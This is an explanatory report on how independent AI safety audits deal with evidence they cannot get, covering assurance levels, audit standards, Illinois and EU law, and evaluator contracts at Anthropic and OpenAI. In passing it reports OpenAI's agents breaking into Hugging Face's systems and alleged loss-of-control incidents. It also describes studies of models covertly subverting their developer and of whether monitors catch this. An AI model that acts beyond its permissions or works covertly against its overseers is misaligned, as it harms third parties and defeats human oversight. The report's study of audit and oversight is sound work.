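# How AI safety audits handle evidence that is classified, confidential or held by others

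## What is an AI safety audit, and what counts as evidence in one?

In an AI safety audit, people outside the company that built an AI system check whether the company's claims about the system's safety are true. A developer may claim, for example, that its model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon, that thieves could not easily copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), or that it releases no new version until the safety team has approved it. Auditors need evidence to check these claims, but they cannot get some of the evidence about frontier AI systems, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time together with the software and safeguards around them. Governments keep some of it secret, outside companies hold some and may refuse to share it, and the developer withholds some as confidential. The auditor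 then has to test the claim another way or decline to give a conclusion on it.

### Audits, capability tests and developers' own reports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third party's verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and its evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification here means confirming a specific claim, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation is broader and covers any measurement or analysis of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it.

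A capability test is at most part of an audit. Testers give the model tasks, such as writing a working exploit, and score the results. The score describes only the version and settings they tested, at the time they tested them. A developer usually runs many models at once, and the public flagship may be the safest of them. If engineers loosen a filter a week after the test, the risk can change even though the model hasn't. The public product may also be well defended while the servers that store the weights are not. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes of this kind, in which a tester draws a wrong conclusion about the whole company from a correct finding about one part of it.

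Developers report on their own models, for example in the "system cards" that many publish with a new model. They can see everything, but they have a stake in the result. Most outside assessors have less of a stake but see only what an ordinary customer sees. An audit is an attempt to give independent assessors an insider's access.

Brundage and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, auditing in their sense did not yet exist. They do, however, count a review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, among the first examples at the lowest level of their scale. METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Terminology is also unsettled. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) prefer the word "review" for a voluntary check on whether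 a company keeps to its own published safety policy, because "audit" tends to imply a more formal process and more assurance. Such a review does not establish whether the policy itself is any good.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much a reader can rely on an audit depends on how much the auditor saw and how much they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. Their scale uses three terms for access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's internals. Grey-box access is somewhere between the two.

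| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; signed company statements; some interviews | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; internal safety arguments; interviews across teams | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
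| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks |

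The paper's sample conclusions show how confidence differs between the levels. At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor can report having reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for this deployment. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place, and at AAL-4 a similar statement would hold even if the company were determined to cheat. Audits at the lower two levels can catch errors and carelessness but are much less likely to catch fraud.

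Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 around $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and called AAL-4 infeasible for the time being. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

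The levels are only a proposal, which their authors call preliminary sketches, and each level grades a whole engagement. Suppose an auditor has months of grey-box access, dozens of interviews and many internal documents, but cannot see the one classified test result behind the claim about biological weapons. The engagement looks like AAL-2, but the auditor is still taking somebody's word on that claim. An audit therefore also needs a judgement of the evidence for each claim, and financial auditors have long had a vocabulary for that.

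### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The vocabulary comes from International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote it for company accounts, so any application to AI is by analogy. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), defines audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion, and requires that evidence to pass two tests.

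Sufficiency is the measure of the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher, and less when the evidence is better. Appropriateness is the measure of its quality, meaning its relevance to the point at issue and its reliability. Gathering more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

Ten test prompts would be too few to support the claim that a model's safeguards block requests for help with nerve agents. Ten thousand would be enough, but if the auditor sent them to last month's version of the model, the results are not relevant to this month's. A spreadsheet of ten thousand passes that the product team typed up by hand may be large enough and relevant, but still not very reliable.

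On reliability, accountancy study guides such as PakAccountants' *ISA 500* and aCOWtancy's *The relevance and reliability of audit evidence* list the standard's rules of thumb. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the organisation, when the auditor obtains it directly, when the organisation has effective controls over how it produces its records, and when it is in documents rather than speech. Put together, these give a rough order. Suppose a developer claims that its model scores below a danger threshold on a set of hacking tests:

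1. What the auditor observes or re-performs: the auditor reruns a sample of the tests.
2. Documents from outsiders: a separate testing firm sends its results straight to the auditor.
3. Internal records: the developer hands over its own test logs.
4. Oral statements: the head of testing describes the results in an interview.

This order simplifies the standard, which makes separate comparisons and allows exceptions. A log that no engineer can alter may well be better evidence than a vague letter from a contractor. Relevance can also change the order. If an auditor reruns a test in October, the result shows what the model does then, but not that anybody ran the test in March, before the release. An internal log from March is better evidence of that than the auditor's own test, and a good witness may be too.

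Four further points in IAASA's text bear directly on evidence that an auditor cannot get. Asking people questions may uncover a false statement, but questions alone do not ordinarily suffice to show that there is none, or that a control works. Interviews are therefore better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Consistent evidence from different sources gives more assurance than each item would alone, particularly where one source is independent of the organisation; this is corroboration, and a second employee repeating what the first one told her is a weak form of it. Where two sources conflict, the auditor has to do further work to resolve the conflict and consider what it does to the rest of the audit. Finally, an absence can itself be evidence. The example in the standard is a management that refuses to sign a statement the auditor has asked for. (Other fields have detailed rules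 on what must follow a refusal, which a later section takes up.)

The threshold for sufficient evidence does not carry over so easily from financial auditing. Accountants also use professional judgement to decide whether they have enough evidence, but they have settled criteria to judge it against. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and no consensus on how large a change in a system must be before an auditor has to look again. Two competent AI auditors could examine the same file and disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, with no common standard to settle it.

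The accounting standard is changing as well. IAASB (2026) opened a consultation on a revised ISA 500 on 5 August, and its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment. The present definitions apply for now, since IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for final standards.

### Four types of information about a developer

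For AI developers in particular, Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources into four types and rate how confidential each source is.

Structural information, such as board minutes and the organisation chart, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information shows how the company turns those intentions into routines, and includes the approval emails and request tickets from a release. Operational information shows what people actually do, which an auditor might learn by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings, or following one safety check from start to finish. Technical information comes from the models and the machines they run on, and includes system logs, test results and model weights.

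The ratings rise unevenly along the same path. No structural evidence is rated above medium, while almost all technical evidence is rated high. The exception is access to a model through its public interface, which anyone can have. The trouble is that the evidence also becomes more useful along that path. An auditor who sees only board minutes and charts can establish what the company meant to do, but very little about whether it did it.

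Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply the same four types to a company's internal auditors and give examples of what each type can support. METR used only procedural documents to review how OpenAI had tested whether its open model gpt-oss-120b could become dangerous after hostile retraining. METR could comment on whether the method was adequate without needing the weights or testing the model. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, needed technical information for its work on scheming, and OpenAI gave it time-limited, rate-limited access to the private reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. Where a company cannot give technical access even with limits like these, Gomez and colleagues hold that the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects the conclusions. Homewood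 and colleagues rate the sensitivity of some procedural documents as "low", but Gomez and colleagues consider it higher, because a description of how a safeguard works can help an attacker get round it. That seems right for anything about security, and it means that developers will have a legitimate reason to withhold even fairly routine documents.

### Why evidence is missing

When auditors cannot obtain evidence they need to support a conclusion, they call this a scope limitation, regardless of who or what caused it. Scope limitations have four common causes, which call for different remedies.

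Some evidence is classified, which means a government has restricted it by law to people with the right authorisation. The developer may not be free to hand it over, and may not have it at all. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits at their highest level may require security clearances and government involvement for this reason.

Some evidence is held by outside companies that refuse to share it. Cloud providers know how much computing power a customer used, and testing firms know what they found. Some customers run a developer's model in data centres they control. An audit contract with the developer does not by itself bind any of these companies, and a testing firm may have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids it to share its findings.

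The developer may also withhold material it could share, sometimes for good reasons. Brundage and colleagues mention trade secrets, privacy law, and export controls that may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A leak of weights or security plans could also do serious damage. Homewood and colleagues describe how an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. But a company with something to hide would give the same reasons, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether they are genuine.

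Some evidence was never written down, because people make decisions in conversation and know things they have not put in any document. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a review may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace, so an audit can itself reduce what gets recorded. Records can also be deleted. IAASA's text notes that some electronic information cannot be retrieved after a certain period, and that the auditor may have to ask the organisation to keep it or do the work while it still exists.

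An auditor may be able to see a classified file with a clearance, get evidence from a cloud provider under a better contract, or view a nervous developer's material in a monitored room. If a record was never made, the auditor can only ask the people who were present, test what is still testable, and have the company keep records from now on. The reasons evidence is unavailable can also overlap. A developer that describes a document as classified may mean that a government has restricted it, or only that it would rather not share it, and the auditor should find out which.

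### What the auditor may see and what the auditor may publish

Discussions of secrecy in audits often conflate whether the auditor gets to see the evidence with how much of it the auditor may share.

How much evidence an auditor sees may not match how much it publishes. One auditor might read every sensitive file in a locked room and publish two pages. Another might spend three weeks with the public version of the product and publish everything it knows. The two-page report could easily deserve more trust. Redaction, the removal of information from a report before others read it, makes the auditor's conclusion harder for readers to check but doesn't weaken it. When the auditor never saw the evidence, the conclusion itself is weaker, however much the report discloses.

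Most proposals describe several levels of disclosure. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators, a lightly redacted version to other employees and relevant government bodies, and a summary to the public, with a signed statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Homewood and colleagues set out a range of options, starting with disclosing nothing. A company may also announce only that a review took place, much as technology firms advertise a security certificate but keep the underlying report private. The public learns very little from such an announcement. Readers can still rely to some extent on a heavily redacted report if it states whether the auditor saw the redacted material.

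The remedies differ as well. Secure computing and supervised reading rooms help with what the auditor may see, while rules on redaction and summaries govern what the public learns. A safety claim can fail for want of access at any of the places where its evidence sits:

| Who holds the evidence | A safety claim that depends on it |
|---|---|
| A government agency, in classified files | "Government testers found that the model gives no serious help with biological weapons." |
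| An outside company, such as a cloud provider | "We carried out no large training runs beyond those we disclosed." |
| The developer, as confidential material | "The model we released is the one that passed our safety tests." |
| Nobody in writing; only the staff who were there | "No one on the safety team objected to the release." |

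## What can an AI auditor demand under present laws and contracts?

As of November 2026, an outside auditor has almost no legal right to see anything inside a frontier AI company. Illinois has passed a law that will create such a right in 2028. The European Commission can already demand documents and access to models, but only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use that power. Elsewhere, auditors see what the developer has agreed to show them. None of these laws or contracts gives an auditor a right to evidence held by a government agency or an outside company.

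### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to make frontier developers hire independent auditors. The act puts this duty on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later.

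The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires a developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" (its own protocols for managing catastrophic risk) and to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. So the auditor mostly checks whether the company follows its own rules, which Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. But the section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who takes the scope literally would also have to assess whether a claim such as "this model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon" is true. Nobody has yet run an audit under the Act, and auditors may well interpret their task more narrowly.

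The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, the developer may impose security protocols, such as forbidding the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove documents, or requiring the auditor to read everything on the company's premises and keep it confidential. None of these examples allows the developer to withhold evidence from the auditor altogether.

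On paper this is a stronger right than any AI evaluator now has by contract, but it has gaps. The Act doesn't appoint anyone to settle disputes about what is "reasonably necessary". The right covers "materials", with no mention of interviews. The Act protects employees who report a danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to the auditor. An engineer who volunteers something to the auditor would need protection from another law, perhaps the state's general Whistleblower Act. A state law also cannot authorise a company to show federally classified material to somebody without a clearance, so the right probably doesn't extend to evidence that federal secrecy law bars the auditor from seeing.

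The Act has no separate penalty for a developer that withholds a document from its auditor. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for a later one, when a developer fails to have the required audit performed. If a developer hires an auditor but withholds an essential file, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the required access does not satisfy the Act. That argument seems reasonable, but no court has heard it. The maximum first penalty is also only 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a company becomes subject to the audit duty. The auditor cannot sue, because only the attorney general can recover penalties.

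A refusal might hurt the developer more if the audit report described it. The report must describe the audit's method and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, but the list of required contents does not include information the auditor requested and did not get. Auditors may still have to report it, since the Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". However, the Act does not identify those standards, and none exist yet specifically for frontier AI.

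The developer controls the published version. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for years. The Act gives the auditor no right to object publicly to a redaction. The state agencies can also demand only a redacted report. However, the drafters evidently expected some unredacted copies to reach the agencies, because another provision exempts any they hold from freedom-of-information requests.

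The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. It may not make payment depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

### California, New York and the bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, give an auditor no right to demand evidence. They share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core template with the Illinois law, so they cover similar companies and also require published safety frameworks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that neither includes Illinois's annual audit. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far it involved third-party evaluators in assessing a new model, but does not require it to involve any. The developer may redact its published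 documents on essentially the same grounds as in Illinois, but no independent reader in California has a right to see the unredacted text, which an auditor in Illinois will read. A developer that turns an auditor away breaks neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act, although it can incur penalties for failing to publish what the law requires or for making false statements.

Two California bills deal more with the auditing profession than with auditors' access. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection in court. A certifier could presumably require access before certifying a developer, but a developer that objected could decline certification. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would set up a public register of AI auditors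 with rules on conflicts of interest. This would help establish who is fit to audit, but it would not give auditors access to any files. Neither bill had made audits compulsory by July 2026, when Levi and colleagues described Illinois as the first state to do so.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is only a bill in the House of Representatives, so no auditor can rely on it. If Congress does pass an audit law, complying with it could also count as complying with the Illinois Act. The state agency would first have to designate the federal law, which it may do only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those required by the Illinois Act. The agency can designate a federal regulation or guidance document on the same condition.

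### The European Union

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier ones for models that carry "systemic risk". The Commission can investigate, but the Act does not require a provider of such a model to hire an auditor.

Under Article 91, the Commission may require a provider to hand over the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and any further information needed to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600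 million, far more than the Illinois penalty. An independent evaluator appointed by the Commission therefore has much stronger legal backing for a request than one hired by the developer.

Trade secrecy is no general defence against these powers, so a provider cannot withhold a document just because it is confidential. Article 78 mainly governs what happens to information after the provider has handed it over. It requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect the trade secrets, source code and classified information they obtain, so the public may never see what the Commission saw. It also requires authorities to ask only for what is strictly necessary.

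Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' responsibility for national security untouched and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. If a developer sells a general model to the public and a modified system to a defence ministry for military use only, the Commission can examine the general model but has no power under the Act to examine the ministry's system. Nobody can therefore use the Act to fully check a claim by the developer that its safeguards apply to every deployment.

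The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to giving outside assessors a role. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they make a real effort to find a qualified evaluator and cannot. Signing is voluntary, though it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. The evaluators test the model, not the company, and what they see depends on their agreement with the developer. A signatory that gives its evaluators too little may have to explain itself to the Commission, but the evaluators cannot enforce anything themselves.

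### The White House Accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatory companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

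Because of the "or", a company could claim to have kept the pledge by letting a firm test one model for a few weeks, which is far less than an audit. Reuters describes the Accord as a single page that lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures and doesn't explain how to carry it out. So the Accord does not settle who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see, what the company may withhold or who decides what the public reads. It is also voluntary. Trump has called it "morally binding", but if a company refuses an auditor's request, the auditor cannot enforce the pledge in court. The pledge's practical effect depends on the contracts that each developer signs.

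### The dispute over publication

Those contracts were under negotiation when the companies signed. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

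The companies worried that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period with access to some internal systems and staff, could take what they learn to a rival. One of Reuters' sources described two proposed precautions: company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time. The second would make auditing harder, because few people have the skills, and someone who has seen two companies run the same test can better judge either one.

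Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

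Reuters' sources are anonymous, but its reporters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic confirmed that it has approval rights over some reports, and OpenAI confirmed that it makes redactions. How much the companies may remove and what evaluators may tell readers about it remain in dispute. Any solution involves a trade-off, since what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risk. For example, a figure for how much AI speeds up a company's own research is valuable to competitors, but it is also what an assessor of runaway AI progress most needs to know.

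An earlier investigation at OpenAI shows how little an evaluator can insist on. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to find out how. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two organisations stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

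### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three-tier scheme that includes this access.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Anthropic's control over publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow investigation needs | The evaluator needs approval to publish | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
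| 2 | More information than in tier 1 | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly | Possibly Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Faculty's tier is less clear. The German technology site Appdated puts Faculty in tier 2, but Anthropic says it approves the reports of new evaluator firms, which fits tier 1 better.

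Faculty's independence is also open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The Illinois Act will bar an auditor with a "financial interest" in the developer, but it doesn't define the term, so a commercial partnership may or may not count.

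METR has six people at Anthropic, with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. These exclusions are understandable, but each limits what METR can verify. Without customer data, METR cannot check for itself how often real users get past the safeguards. If Anthropic's lawyers run the inquiry into an incident, their findings may be privileged and so withheld from METR. Without the architecture, it is harder to judge a claim about how much of a model's reasoning appears in the text it writes, because that depends partly on how the model passes information from one step to the next.

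Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Reuters reports that it can require only "narrowly defined" redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. METR's own reports, published three weeks later, describe a wider power. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but METR had to work under the terms, so its account is probably the better guide to what happened on this assessment.

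METR studied how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own AI research. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

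The table shows readers that METR saw the evidence, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning. This matters more than usual here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A reader loses little by taking an auditor's word that a log plainly records a failed test, but with evidence this ambiguous, the reader has to trust the auditor's judgement as well as its honesty.

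There is some evidence that Anthropic did not use redaction to hide disagreement. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the same redaction terms. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that could redact whatever it wanted might well have removed the second judgement.

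Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's internal risk report in October, under older terms. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* states that Anthropic could veto the review entirely and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from the risk report, which left Anthropic little to remove. METR's embedded team in November also had extensive other non-public data, and its published report had large redactions even though its rights were stronger.

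### OpenAI's four agreements

In response to Anthropic's September pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators with employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI described the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. The assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Each assessor's access depends on what its evaluation needs.

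| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | Covers that run only; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
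| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to an audit. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong testing does not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms. Apollo will publish two reports listing the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect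 its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

These publication terms are not obviously worse than METR's at Anthropic, but the access is narrower, which has drawn most of the criticism. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which employees the team may speak to. According to Apollo's announcement, OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Most requests could fall under one of these grounds. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is less expansive than the assessment METR had proposed.

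Mowshowitz adds that the assessors have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

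Some of these critics have a stake in the matter. The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the researchers had just lost their jobs. But most of the criticism is based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published themselves, so readers can check it. Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the work valuable, and would accept the agreements as a first step. Still, the critics seem to be right that this is not employee-like access. An employee who notices something odd can ask a colleague about it or search old messages, while an assessor with a fixed scope and an approved list of contacts may have to ask OpenAI for permission first, which shows OpenAI where the assessor is looking.

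If OpenAI claims that it releases no model until its safety team has approved it, none of the four assessors has the job of checking that claim. That gap may matter more than their lack of a Slack account. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would have to check the claim if it is part of OpenAI's published framework.

A refusal under any of these contracts has few consequences. Some evaluators may report the refusal, and any of them could in principle withdraw. Neither step produces the missing evidence, and withdrawing also ends the evaluator's existing access.

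### Evidence that somebody else holds

All of these instruments limit an auditor's rights to the developer's own organisation. The Illinois Act places its duties on developers, and its definition of a developer covers only nongovernmental bodies. A federal agency that tested a model before release, as the US government has done, therefore has no duty to the auditor. A cloud company has duties only if it trains frontier models itself. Google is both a developer and a cloud host, but an auditor of Google's models would have no right to the computing records of Google's cloud customers, and an auditor of one of those customers would have no right to demand that customer's records from Google.

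An Illinois audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including the employees and contractors responsible for carrying them out. The auditor may therefore have to judge contractors' work without any right to see their files. For example, ITPro has named Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems, as the source of the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditor investigating those incidents would need Irregular's records as well as the developer's, and would have to ask Irregular to share them voluntarily.

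The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have the same limit, since Articles 91 and 92 are directed at the model's provider. The White House Accord commits, at most, its signatories. The evaluation contracts restrict only one outsider, the evaluator, through confidentiality clauses and perhaps a ban on working for another lab.

An auditor can still get some outside evidence through the developer. The Illinois right covers "all materials reasonably necessary", which presumably includes cloud invoices, a contractor's test report or a letter from an agency if the developer has a copy and may lawfully share it. The Commission can ask a provider for the same kinds of material. But these copies come through the company under audit, and the auditor cannot tell from them what the outside body chose not to send. A state attorney general who sues a developer is better placed, because a party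 to a lawsuit can ask the court to order outside companies to produce their records. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over what he describes as 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro.

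## What do audit standards in other fields require when evidence is refused?

Auditors in other fields also have clients who refuse to provide evidence. Their standards can't force a client to produce a document, but they set out what the auditor must do next. In financial auditing, a company that refuses may not receive a clean opinion.

### The procedure in ISA 705

IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* (2015) covers cases in which an auditor cannot give a clean opinion on a company's accounts because the accounts are wrong or because the auditor lacks the evidence to tell whether they are. The latest Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), keeps the same procedure for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

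The procedure starts when management blocks access to some evidence after the auditor has accepted the job, and the auditor expects to be unable to give a clean opinion without it. Suppose a retailer has assets of €100 million, including €8 million of stock in one warehouse, and its managers refuse to let the auditor watch the annual stock count.

1. The auditor asks management to lift the restriction. If the refusal was a misunderstanding about site safety, the matter ends here.
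2. If management still refuses, the auditor tells the board, or whoever else oversees the managers. The auditor may skip this step only if everyone on the board is also a manager.
3. The auditor looks for alternative procedures, meaning other ways to test the same figure. If the managers allow a visit a month later, the auditor could count the stock then and work back to the year-end figure from delivery and sales records.
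4. If no alternative gives enough evidence, the auditor decides what the gap does to the opinion.

Telling the board matters because the directors may not know what the managers have refused. The auditor must also show them the proposed wording of any weakened opinion, which gives them a last chance to supply the evidence.

If an alternative procedure provides enough evidence, ISA 705 does not treat the refusal as a scope limitation, and the auditor can still give a clean opinion. The auditor may still have to raise the estimated risk of fraud because of the refusal, or reconsider whether to keep the client.

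If the auditor still cannot get the evidence, they consider how much harm an undetected error could do. An error is material if it could change what a reader of the accounts would decide. It is pervasive if, in the auditor's judgement, it is not confined to specific items in the accounts, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure fundamental to understanding them.

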